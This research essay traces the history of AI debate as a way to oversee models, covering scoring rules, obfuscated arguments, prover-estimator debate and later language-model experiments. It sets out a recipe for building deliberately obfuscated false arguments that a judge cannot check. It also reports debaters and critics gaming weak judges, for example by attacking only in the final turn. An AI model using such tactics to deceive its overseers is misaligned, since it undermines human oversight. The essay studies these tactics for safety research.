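Scores are measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. Over 100 such claims, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 on each of the 98 that are true, or 2.0 in total. They lose about 5.3 on each of the two that are false, or 10.6 in total, so they finish 8.6 nats behind despite winning 98 times. Barnes and Christiano informally describe the difference as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other, and they train debaters to maximise this expected score instead of their chance of winning.

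The size of the advantage matters when debaters also have to pay to recurse. If payments use the same units, the honest debater still comes out ahead on average after one payment of 0.05 to expose this exaggeration, but two payments would total 0.10, more than the 0.086 they expect to gain.

Scoring is also difficult because the rule has to compare the stated probability with an outcome, and if nobody can check the answer directly, the outcome is the judge's verdict. Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of claims, whether they are true or false. A claim with a 98% chance of being true then has only an 88.4% chance of being accepted. The scoring rule would favour a debater who says 88.4% over an honest one who says 98%, by about 0.11 nats on average. It therefore rewards accurate beliefs only as far as the judge's verdicts are reliable.

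### Claims that can't all be true

Separate probabilities can also misrepresent what a debater knows. Suppose the honest debater has looked up the number of primes below a million, which is 78,498. The dishonest debater claims there are 78,499 and gives counts for each half of the range that add up to that total.

The honest debater knows that the counts can't both be right, but may not know which is wrong. If they give each count a 50% chance of being right and the judge treats the two as independent, the judge will put the chance that both are right at 25%. The honest debater would then seem to accept a 25% chance that a total they know is false is correct.

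Barnes and Christiano solve this by conditioning, which means giving a probability on the assumption that something else is true. When one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters must answer each one assuming that that debater's answers to the earlier questions were right. The honest debater can say that there is a 50% chance that the first count is right, and a 0% chance that the second is right if the first is. The chance that both are right is 0.5 × 0, or zero.

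This works for longer arguments too. Suppose the dishonest debater makes ten claims, and the honest debater knows that exactly one is false but not which one. They should give the first claim a 90% chance of being true. If the first is true, the false one is among the other nine, so the second has an 8 in 9 chance, the third 7 in 8, and so on. The ninth has a 1 in 2 chance, and the tenth has none. If they instead gave each claim 90%, without assuming the earlier claims were true, the judge might conclude there was a 35% chance that all ten were true.

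The honest debater still has to justify the zero. In the prime-counting example, they derived it from the total they looked up rather than from knowledge of the numbers in the second half. If the debate recurses into the second count, they have to persuade the judge that the total is right or find the mistake in the count itself.

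## The obfuscated arguments that no rule change fixed

An honest debater who knows that a total is wrong, but not which of two counts is wrong, can express this in probabilities but still can't find the mistake. The debate has to end on one small claim, and an honest debater who chooses that claim by guessing will usually pick a true one. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a dishonest debater can often create this situation on purpose, and that they had no rule to prevent it.

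### The long computation problem

Barnes and colleagues had noticed the difficulty by the end of 2019 and called it the long computation problem. Their rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so a dishonest debater could make up a very large, slightly wrong argument. The honest debater had no good reply unless they knew which part was wrong.

The problem came up when Barnes was playing both sides of a debate about whether water squirts further from one of two pipes. She believed that without friction the two jets had to go equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A sound argument for a difference would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy. But she could also argue for a difference like this:

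- Where a fluid flows faster, its pressure is lower, as long as it isn't rising or falling (the Bernoulli principle).
- According to this principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
- Higher pressure makes water squirt further, so that pipe squirts further.

The Bernoulli principle assumes no loss of energy, and Barnes, the honest debater, had already ruled out a difference under that assumption. The argument therefore had to contain a mistake. She was pretty sure of this but couldn't say where the mistake was.

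A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then be comparing two whole arguments, which recursion was meant to avoid.

They also described a counting version. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only within short ranges, can estimate longer ranges fairly well, and happen to know the exact total for one very long range. The dishonest debater adds 8 to that total, estimates the count for each half, and adjusts both estimates equally until they add up to the false total. The honest debater can only make the same estimates, so they have to guess which half to attack at each split.

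The false argument contains roughly eight errors, and each guess excludes about half of the remaining ones. After three guesses about one is left, and after twenty the chance of reaching an error is about 1 in 130,000. By contrast, when the honest debater knew every count, twenty splits were enough to find a single extra prime in a list of a million numbers.

### One false step in 1,024

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can build such an argument deliberately. The dishonest debater wants to defend F, which is false. They pick another proposition, A, that both debaters consider equally likely to be true or false, and make two claims:

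- A is true.
- A implies F, written A ⇒ F.

In logic, A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false. Since F is false, exactly one of the claims A and A ⇒ F is false. If A is true, the false claim is A ⇒ F, and otherwise it is A. The honest debater understands this but can't choose which claim to attack without knowing whether A is true.

The dishonest debater then splits both claims in the same way. To support A, they pick another even-chance proposition, B, and claim that B ⇒ A and that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To support A ⇒ F, they pick C and make the matching pair of claims. This gives four steps, and exactly one of them is false:

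| If A is | and | the only false step is |
|---|---|---|
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each case has a one in four chance. After ten splits there are 1,024 steps, and only one is false. The debate follows a single path and the judge checks a single step, so an honest debater who guesses at every split has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. Otherwise, the judge sees the dishonest debater defending something true. Ten more splits would cut the chance to about one in a million, and the dishonest debater would only have to write two claims in each added round.

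Ordinary subjects don't have neat propositions like A and B, so Barnes and Christiano also give a looser method. The debater looks for a smaller claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, then repeats the process. After many repetitions, they are either defending something true or have collected many useful false assumptions.

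### Both sides can say there is an error somewhere

The judge can't rely on an honest debater's claim that an argument contains an error the debater can't locate, because a dishonest debater can make the same claim about an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Finding those primes is extremely hard, but quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. The honest debater says that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself, and supports this with the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says it has none, and supports this by choosing some number X and claiming that there is no factor below X and none above it.

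The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't always tell which, because then they could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor. They can only say that one of the claims must be wrong because their own argument is right. The dishonest debater replies that the proof about the test must contain a mistake, but that they can't find it because the proof is long.

If the debaters keep expanding either argument, they reach a small step that one of them calls correct and the other calls very probably correct. Every step the judge checks will be right in the honest argument, and almost every step will be right in the dishonest one, so the judge can tell them apart only by checking a large share of the steps. With enough computing power for that, debate would be unnecessary, because both sides could write out their entire proofs and a model trained to imitate a human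 checker could read them.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater may be able to persuade the judge that finding a mistake in a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof is sound. Barnes made the same point to Filan, adding that the proof wouldn't be very long. The judge could also learn to distrust arguments that depend on a famously hard calculation.

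This defence fails when the honest debater can't convince the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one. The opponent might have missed it, or the honest debater may not know whether the opponent would have found it. The honest debater may also know this only from experience with many similar problems, and have no argument that would persuade a layperson. Barnes and Christiano point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

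### Why the earlier rules don't help

The team's earlier rules help an honest debater who knows where the opponent's argument fails. Without that knowledge, the debater can still object and recurse, but only by choosing a branch at random.

Cross-examination exposes a debater who changes their story, but the dishonest debater doesn't need to change it here. Every saved copy can give the same clear definition of A, B and C, and none can reveal where the error is, because none knows. The meta-debate question doesn't help either, because it deals with true claims that fail to support the conclusion, while in the logic example each pair of claims implies the claim above it.

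Conditioning lets the honest debater say that A has an even chance of being true, and that A ⇒ F is certainly false if A is true. But to defend that certainty, they would have to show that F is false, which is what the debate was about.

Recursion payments make matters worse for the honest debater. Suppose the debate over the ten-split argument reaches its last step. The honest debater accurately gives the remaining claim a 99.90% chance of being true, and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the honest debater gains about 0.0013 nats on average. A single recursion payment of 0.05 would be nearly forty times as large as that gain.

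Barnes told Filan that the team thought it had fixed problems such as ambiguity by changing the mechanism, but that this class of problem needed "a completely different approach".

### What limited debaters can prove

The theorems behind debate avoid the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who can search the whole argument for the flaw. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best strategy might be too hard for real debaters to compute. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating in ordinary language can often create such cases. If so, the weakness extends beyond a few special mathematical problems.

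They describe the loss in terms of a complexity class called MA, short for Merlin–Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computing power but can't be trusted. He writes one proof, whose length can grow only polynomially with the length of the question. Arthur, who has polynomial time and can flip coins, reads the proof and must reach the right verdict with high probability, usually at least two-thirds. Complexity theorists believe MA is much smaller than PSPACE or NEXP.

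Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can only run polynomial-time computations, debate can be trusted only for conclusions in MA. The team had hoped that the debaters could justify an exponentially large argument by exploring one path through it. Under the new limit, someone has to be able to write the whole argument down. A debater that can carry out a billion steps could support an argument of about that size, far more than a person could read. It couldn't support one with 2¹⁰⁰ steps, even though a path through it involves only a hundred choices.

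An argument can also be trustworthy because it is robust, meaning its conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong. If the conclusion can fail only when at least a tenth of the steps are false, checking 44 random steps of an argument that fails will find a false one 99% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions don't have arguments this small or this robust. Experts can rightly be 90% confident in far more things than they can justify to a layperson step by step. A physicist may find an answer quickly using a concept that took years to learn, and trust the concept because it has worked before. Without the concept, the same argument may become so long that the physicist couldn't find an error in it.

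### The evidence from physics

Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three physics questions, about the icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws without reading every step, and at the early splits it was unclear which half contained the mistake. As far as they could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

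The researchers also looked for ways to recognise these arguments. One possible sign is that the argument doesn't match the reasoning that led the debater to their answer. But an honest debater who relied on intuition also has to construct a different argument for the judge.

Honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, were long and depended on every step being right, so these traits did not tell them apart either. Two honest trees had about 30 steps each when less than half filled in. The debaters' estimates for the final steps were never further apart than about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to ask for that much certainty.

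A reader noticed that in the ball-on-a-string tree, the honest debater's probabilities matched those of someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The reader asked whether the team had shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the errors. "Not systematically," a team member replied, adding that they would be excited for people to run such experiments. They also cautioned that models might use this strategy even if people aren't naturally good at it.

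The logic example leaves little doubt that obfuscated arguments exist when neither debater can settle the propositions those arguments depend on. The evidence that they are common in other subjects is much weaker, because the people who reported the problem also wrote the trees and judged how hard the flaws were to find. They don't report how often another physicist missed the flaw or how often a judge chose the wrong answer because of it.

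Barnes acknowledged to Filan in April 2021 that the team hadn't firmly established the problem, but she felt pessimistic about it. She thought she might notice something odd about an obfuscated argument in mechanics, because energy arguments are usually simpler than arguments about forces, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looked like. This makes it plausible that judges, who know less than the debaters, would do even worse.

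### Proposed remedies and the end of the human experiments

One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. A team member agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the honest debater's reasons would be hard to defend. The debater might only be able to say that they had done a lot of physics problems and felt that this approach gets messy, which a judge without that experience couldn't check.

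Requiring both sides to write out their full arguments in advance prevents obfuscation, because an honest debater can go through the opponent's text and find the unsupported step. A team member replied that this proposal was close to how they imagined running debate in practice, but that it can't go beyond the complexity class MA.

Iterated amplification, the related method that splits a question among copies of a model, has a similar weakness. A team member explained that the model may split a question into sub-questions it doesn't know how to answer. The resulting tree of sub-questions can lead to a wrong answer and still look good unless someone expands the whole tree.

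Barnes and Christiano saw two ways forward. Researchers could identify a restricted kind of argument in which debaters reliably find flaws, or they could find a way to trust what a model has learned from data without verifying each case by debate. Christiano had been working on the second approach, which the team called "learning the prior" and later "imitative generalisation".

Debate handles learned rules of thumb badly. A debater could claim that a rule worked on each half of its training data, and invite the opponent to challenge either claim. But neither debater will remember how well the rule did on each example, so this becomes another argument with a flaw that nobody can find.

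Imitative generalisation would instead collect what the model has learned in a form that people can inspect. Barnes explained it to Filan using photographs of dogs. A classifier trained on huskies in snow may learn to recognise the snow. Under imitative generalisation, a system searches for written instructions that help people label the training photographs correctly, and people also judge how plausible the instructions are. They would rate a rule about snow low and a description of a fluffy, wolf-like dog higher. They then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and a model learns from those labels. Barnes said nobody had a practical version that seemed likely to work. A real set of instructions might have to be as rich as a large neural network, and people would still have to understand it.

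Barnes and Christiano thought that machine learning experiments or theoretical work would probably be better than human experiments for studying this. By the time of the interview, Barnes had stopped working on debate. The change of method makes sense because the open question was now how to check knowledge that a model has absorbed from data and can't explain, and researchers can't learn much about that from human debaters.

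### Doubly-efficient debate

Later theoretical work dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, considered problems that an algorithm can solve in T steps, some of which may call for a human judgement. They proved that there is a form of debate in which:

- the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T;
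- the number of human judgements stays constant however large T is;
- the honest debater has a clear advantage even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

For a problem that takes a million steps, T log T is about twenty million, ignoring constant factors. The honest debater therefore does only moderately more work than solving the problem directly would take. The result also allows for judges whose answers vary at random, which the 2018 theory did not.

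The debaters can't get stuck on an obfuscated argument here because they have to spell out the full argument in steps that a person could judge, rather than break hard questions into claims that neither of them can evaluate. The honest debater has enough computing power to go through every step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes this as a significant sacrifice. In its software example, the debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. This is the same trade-off as writing out both arguments first, but with a proof of what it requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed obfuscated arguments as future work.

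### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Two years later, the same three researchers brought recursion back. By then Irving was at the UK's AI Security Institute and the other two were at Google DeepMind. In their new format, one debater, Alice, is the prover and the other, Bob, is the estimator. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, describe a round like this:

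1. Alice breaks the current claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each one is true, assuming particular answers to the ones before it.
3. Alice picks a claim on which she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. That claim becomes the subject of the next round.

The judge checks whether Bob's new estimates are consistent with his estimate for the claim above them. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains if Bob was wrong in the direction she named and loses if he was wrong in the other direction. The stakes grow each round, so one late success can outweigh all her earlier losses.

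Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Exactly one of those ten claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob can give each one a 90% chance of being true without having to locate the error.

If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she will be right nine times out of ten and gain 0.1, in proportion to Bob's error. The other time she loses 0.9. Her average gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or zero. To gain on average, she would have to know which range contains the factor. Ignorance of the flaw's location protected the dishonest debater under the 2020 rules, but here it prevents her from winning.

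### What the theorem guarantees

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* contains two main guarantees. The first, soundness, is that if Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low without using much more computing power than she does. This holds even when her argument is obfuscated. The second, completeness, is that if Alice is honest, she can secure a minimum reward against any Bob, however powerful, provided she can answer every smaller claim correctly and her argument is stable.

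An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims change the probability of its main claim by even less. Formally, it is (ε, ρ)-stable if changing each smaller claim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's probability by less than ρε, where ρ is less than 1. The main theorem uses ρ = ½, so if ε is 10 percentage points, the main claim's probability must change by less than 5.

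If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims that must all be true, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 90% lowers the conclusion's probability to about 35%, so the argument is far from stable. If the conclusion instead follows from a majority of three independent pieces of evidence, the same drop leaves it at about 97%, which is within the limit.

Without stability, a dishonest Bob can spread a large error across many small ones. Suppose Alice's true conclusion depends on a hundred claims that must all be true. Bob gives the conclusion a 37% chance and each claim a 99% chance, which is consistent because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. Whichever claim Alice challenges, Bob's estimate is only one percentage point too low. If that claim has a hundred parts of its own, Bob can give each one 99.99%, which makes his error smaller still. After enough of these steps, Alice gains almost nothing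 by exposing the error.

Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a suitable stable argument exists if each human judgement rests on enough independent pieces of evidence. The argument takes a majority vote over that evidence, a technique John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. But the debate itself can't verify that the evidence is independent. If three reports copied the same mistake, the vote would look stable and give the wrong answer. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, but anyone who uses voting to make arguments stable needs some other reason to believe the evidence is independent.

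The guarantee also holds only on average. The judge may not identify the right debater in a particular debate, but over many debates the rewards favour a prover who answers correctly. If the conditions hold almost always, the proportion of correct answers at equilibrium is greater than 1 − 4ε, which is 96% when ε is 0.01 and 60% when ε is 0.1.

The new format makes training more efficient than choosing branches at random. If a question has length n and its full argument has length n³, a random search would need on the order of n³ debates to catch one flaw, while the new format needs about n to produce a useful training signal. For n = 1,000, that is a billion debates compared with a thousand, ignoring constants.

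Those constants could be enormous, though. The bound on Bob's computation includes the factor 2²ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is about a million for ten claims and about 10⁴⁸ for eighty, and the theorem requires more claims per round as arguments get longer or ε gets smaller. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody can run, because it needs access to the true answers. It shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but not that training would find it.

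Like the cross-examination proof, the result assumes that neither debater can hide anything from the other. When a reader asked what happens if only Alice knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that Bob has to be a similar model with access to her reasoning or context. He agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against.

### Should the new result change minds?

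Barnes replied to the 2025 post. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also thought the paper's title was a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau, who has written about debate with Irving, asked why. He wondered whether she had already understood that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness. If so, he thought, the paper should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. He also suggested that she might think the proof that a good Bob exists was too weak to matter in practice.

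Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscated arguments as a completeness problem. A judge can achieve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. In 2020, she and Christiano had described the difficulty as telling obfuscated arguments apart from honest ones that are just as long and fragile. She didn't think the new format solved the examples in their 2020 account.

The definition of stability supports her. She calls it "pretty strong" because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be correct. An honest Alice with such a proof could lose to a Bob who assigns slightly low probabilities throughout, just as a dishonest Alice would. Unlike the 2020 rules, the new format therefore protects the judge from deception, but it may do so by rejecting much of what an honest expert knows.

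How much it rejects depends on how often true answers have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper doesn't settle this, and Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. Barnes suggested that the honest debaters in her own experiments may have used the wrong tactics, and could have built sturdier arguments from more independent lines of evidence. She also thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscating any claim doesn't work in general. As an example of the opposite case, she said a model might learn to translate a language from untranslated text alone, and know that a translation is right without having a compact argument that a person could follow.

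## Which rules later language-model debates kept and which they dropped

Researchers who tested debate after 2020 mostly went back to free text. They also went back to a kind of task OpenAI had set aside, in which debaters can read a whole text and the judge can't. Several of the 2020 rules reappeared, though usually for the later researchers' own reasons.

### One or two turns about a science fiction story

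Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY about long texts, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for their assigned answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. A writer earned a bonus of $0.10 when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and $0.50 when a judge chose a wrong one, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

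The 194 judges were Mechanical Turk workers. Each had 90 seconds with the story, so they could skip the arguments and search the text themselves. On the largest group of questions, about half of the set, judges were right this often:

- 68.0% of the time with the story alone;
- 73.3% with the story and the quotations;
- 71.7% with the story, the quotations and the arguments.

The judges benefited from the quotations but not from the arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

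The writers had not answered each other's arguments, so the researchers suspected that debate needed rebuttals. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired ten writers to add a counter-argument to each earlier argument. They also chose better judges, keeping the top 16 of 32, and gave them up to five minutes for each decision. With the story and quotations, these judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, and they abstained on the rest. After also reading the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant.

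These results provide little evidence about the rules OpenAI had developed. Neither paper cites the OpenAI writeups, and no debater could press an opponent for more than one turn. The judges could also look things up in the story, so they needed little from the debaters. Dense technical writing and long texts are both hard to check quickly, and the researchers chose long stories as a case study of the second kind.

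### Debaters who could quote a story the judge never saw

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge altogether. Their 19 participants, who debated and judged in turn, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debating team. A debate went like this:

1. The judge reads the question and gives a probability for each of the two answers.
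2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's. Each has 750 characters, and up to 250 of those may be quotations, which the interface highlights so that the judge knows they are genuine.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities. The debaters then reply one after the other.
4. The judge repeats step 3 or ends the debate.

The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the correct answer and t is the number of times they continued the debate. This is a proper scoring rule with a time penalty. A judge who is 90% sure gains on average from another round if it raises their confidence by about two percentage points.

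The researchers' baseline, called consultancy, replaced the two debaters with a single expert who answered the judge's questions. The expert argued for the correct answer half of the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and showed the judge only 3.5% of the story.

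Consultancy failed mainly because nobody was there to produce the missing evidence. Human experts defending a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. But consultancy did about as well as debate when GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who rejected its answer in 87% of the consultancies where it was wrong but accepted it in only 74% of those where it was right.

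The free-text format seems to have caused less trouble than it did at OpenAI. There were about 24 wrong verdicts in the human debates. The researchers blamed confusing exchanges for only 4% of them, which is one debate. In 46% the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, in 25% the judge had stopped after a single round, and in 21% the honest debater had not responded properly to the opponent. (A debate could have several faults.)

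The early pilots by Michael and colleagues ran into problems that would have been familiar to the OpenAI team. Because judges could not speak, debaters kept arguing about points they weren't sure they had refuted, and nobody cleared up the judges' basic confusions. Michael and colleagues fixed this by letting the judge talk. The OpenAI team had tried that in 2019 and still found the debates unreliable. One likely reason for the difference is that a question about a story often depends on a few passages that the debaters can quote, while a judge of a physics debate has to follow an unfamiliar concept.

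Michael and colleagues also looked for obfuscated arguments and did not find them to be a significant problem. They pointed out that their setting differed a lot from OpenAI's and that the problem might still appear on harder questions. I think they are right, because the ten-split argument that defeated the 2020 rules needs a long chain of claims that neither debater can check, and such a chain is hard to build about a short story both debaters have read.

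### Why Anthropic chose not to impose a structure

Researchers at Anthropic and New York University wrote an agenda for debate between language models, which *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* quotes at length. The agenda rules out any "externally-imposed structure." Debaters learn how best to convince the judge, while the judge learns which habits of argument lead to accurate verdicts. The judge bases the verdict on the whole of one continuous transcript, with no tree of claims and no single disputed claim that settles the debate.

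According to the agenda, this should make debate less brittle. The OpenAI team had also seen that brittleness: a debater with the right answer could lose because of one badly prepared branch. The drawback is that some questions take enormous effort to settle, and others may become impossible to settle. The aim is therefore smaller than that of recursive debate, which was supposed to let a judge trust arguments far too long to read. Here, a judge should be able to learn anything that a debater can fully justify to them.

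Anthropic's first experiments had an even simpler format, in which each debater wrote only an opening statement and never saw the other side's. Anthropic chose this format because models in earlier attempts had failed to engage with their opponents and couldn't stay coherent for several rounds. A program checked every quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, and the judge was told to trust only the verified ones. Both the debaters and the judge were versions of Claude 2.

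The researchers used reinforcement learning to reward a debater for how strongly the judge preferred its answer, and they also trained the judge on questions with known answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge, trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments, stayed at about 67%. The judge was therefore using the arguments, but stronger debaters did not clearly lead to more accurate verdicts, as proponents of debate hope they will.

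### Stronger debaters, better verdicts

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also used QuALITY stories and hid them from the judge. Two copies of a model defended assigned answers for three rounds, writing at the same time in each. Each argument could have at most 150 words, so a transcript had at most 900. A tool checked the debaters' quotations, as one had at Anthropic. In one version the judge could also comment between rounds.

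To get more persuasive debaters without training them, the researchers had the model write up to 16 versions of each argument and let another model pick the most convincing one. They had 21 human judges, selected from 30 for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. The results were:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
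| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. This fits the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but they showed it only for stories with quotations that the judge could trust, and the debaters hadn't trained against the judge.

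*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first case in which training models to debate, rather than selecting their best arguments, made a judge more accurate. Also in 2024, Zac Kenton and colleagues tried a format called open debate, in which the first debater chooses its own answer instead of being assigned one that may be false, and the second has to oppose it.

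### The rules side by side

| Rule | OpenAI, 2019–2020 | Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Michael and colleagues | *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simultaneous moves | Yes, for arguments and objections | First arguments only | Opening statements only | Yes, one statement each | Yes, in every round |
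| Length limits | 250 characters for an argument | 500 characters for a first argument | 750 characters a turn | One statement, no cap on quotations | 150 words an argument |
| Explicit claims | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recursion | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Cross-examination of a saved copy | Yes, with human substitutes | No | No | No | No |
| Payments | Debaters pay to choose a branch | No | Judge pays for each extra round | No | No |
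| Judge interaction | Early free-text debates only | No | Yes | No | In one version |
| Verified quotes | Not a fixed rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These experiments all assigned debaters their sides and kept turns short, but none used explicit claims, recursion or cross-examination, the three rules OpenAI had spent most of its effort on.

Michael and colleagues discuss the OpenAI physics debates but don't credit them for any rule, even where the rules are similar. They say they assigned the sides because they needed one debater to be right, and made the openings simultaneous so that the first speaker couldn't frame the whole debate, which had also worried the OpenAI team. For their scoring rule, they cite the statistical literature. The judge's penalty for an extra round looks like a recursion payment, but it gives the judge more time, while a recursion payment lets a debater choose what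 to argue about. Khan and colleagues credit Michael's group for consultancy and Anthropic's researcher for the quotation check.

Later researchers did take the obfuscated arguments problem directly from OpenAI. Because of this problem, the Anthropic agenda lets a debate go undecided if neither side makes a complete case. Michael and colleagues ask the judge for probabilities partly so that a judge who can't follow a debate can say so. They suggest that, in the worst case, judges could side with a debater only when that debater has proved their point. They recognise that this gives up much of the original idea that a claim becomes credible because the opponent couldn't refute it.

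Michael and colleagues describe the OpenAI debates as having no evidence and no interaction with the judge. That is true of the structured format, but not entirely true of the whole project. Judges talked to debaters in 2019, and at least one of the argument trees published from 2020 relied on quotations from Wikipedia.

Researchers chose the task more for convenience than because they disagreed with OpenAI. The stories are fiction, so judges rarely know the answer beforehand. In 91% of Michael's debates, the judge's first estimate was between 45% and 55%. The questions have known answers, so researchers can score verdicts, and there are enough questions to produce hundreds of verdicts. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that hiding a text from the judge creates only a limited kind of expertise, and that their result might not carry over to gaps in reasoning or knowledge between debaters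 and judges. Barnes and colleagues had moved away from text tasks for much the same reason.

### Debate in 2025 and 2026

Michael and colleagues listed as a limitation that their judges had no strong opinions to begin with. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested two groups of judges with different beliefs about COVID-19 on claims about the disease. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. Consultants who agreed with a judge tended to strengthen the judge's belief whether or not it was right. Debate did better than consultancy on a subject that invites belief bias, but about three in ten verdicts after debate were still wrong.

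Work in 2026 moved away from hidden texts and towards tasks where the debater is simply a stronger model than the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a strong model proposes a solution to a problem in code, mathematics or logic. A second copy decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. Nobody assigns the sides. The researchers measured the judge with macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions, so that a judge can't score well just by approving everything. A score of 1 is perfect. On programming problems, with between 975 and 988 for each pairing, the scores were:

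| Debaters and judge | Debate | Consultancy | One critique, no rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | 0.833 | 0.692 | 0.846 |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | 0.791 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.752 |

Debate helped a lot in the first pairing and hardly at all in the other two. The weakest judges summarised the arguments instead of checking them. Even the better judges relied heavily on the critic and were much worse at recognising a correct solution when the critic was wrong. Rebuttals didn't help, which fits the suspicion that judges were mostly copying a stronger model's opinion.

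Julian Michael, the first author of the 2023 study, thought this format was closer to a grader with some extra scaffolding than to adversarial debate, and argued that oversight research has to test the adversarial case. His objection seems fair to me, because testing a critic that is free to agree shows little about what happens when a debater has a reason to mislead. The researchers replied that they had wanted a fair comparison with a consultant that chooses its own answer, and that they planned to test both kinds of game under training.

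A project in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, trained the debaters and reported the results in July 2026. One copy of a Qwen model proposed a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and the other was always assigned to attack it, with a weaker Llama model as judge. The solutions became more accurate over training, and improved more than when a single model trained for the judge's approval. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In the longer version of the debate, the critic also learned to agree at first and attack in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

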